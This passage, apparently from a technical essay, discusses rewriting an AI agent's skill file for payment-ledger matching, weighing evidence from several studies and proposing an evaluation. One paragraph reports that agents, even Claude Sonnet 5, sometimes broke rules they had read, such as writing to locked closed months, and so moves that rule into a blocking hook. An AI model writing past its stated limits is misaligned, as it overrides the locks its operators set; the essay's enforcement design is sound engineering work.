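DEFAULTS, ONLY IF THE REQUEST LEAVES THEM OPEN
- Save as exports/matches.csv.
- Run the ledger check once, before finishing.

In one method, the agent first matches payments by invoice number and exact amount. It then runs scripts/solve.py only on payments that are still unmatched. If the script takes more than five minutes, the agent stops it and lists those payments as unmatched.

Closed months are locked. Report any payment that belongs to one.
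```

The narrower description should stop the agent from opening the skill for unrelated ledger work. GRASP narrows skills in a similar way, and ASSAY split a rule about reading every page of results into one version for browsing and another for buying a known item. But ASSAY's whole rewriting step added only 2 points on 168 tasks, which is not enough to establish a benefit. Neither study tested the phrase "Not for supplier invoices", which might draw the agent's attention to those invoices.

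Separating the request from the defaults addresses the misplaced files in SWE-Skills-Bench. Cheng and colleagues proposed marking replaceable values but did not test the marking separately. Huang tested a similar approach, adding a sentence stating that the task overrides the skill. Adding the sentence fixed 12 of the 23 cases that the skill had broken, but it broke 8 that had passed both with and without the skill, and the overall gain was not reliable. The WebShop result suggests a stronger version, in which software copies the user's actual path into the guidance.

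The lighter method is a response to the timeouts on the exam-scheduling task. Li and colleagues' advice to include shorter procedures and fallbacks is also only a proposal. Koyluoglu included a fallback in the finance advice but did not report what happened when it was removed. Running the ledger check once instead of after every change will save time but may let some mistakes through.

The rule about closed months moves into a hook that blocks any write to `ledger/closed/`, including writes through shell commands. This change is the best supported, because even Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes broke rules it had read. The skill keeps its last line so that the agent has the reason for a failed write and the next step.

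The rewrite as a whole is untested. A team could run the agent several times each with no skill, the old skill and the new skill, on at least 60 tasks that it already passes, and compare the results. Some of those tasks should involve supplier invoices, to show whether the description alone changes the agent's behavior.
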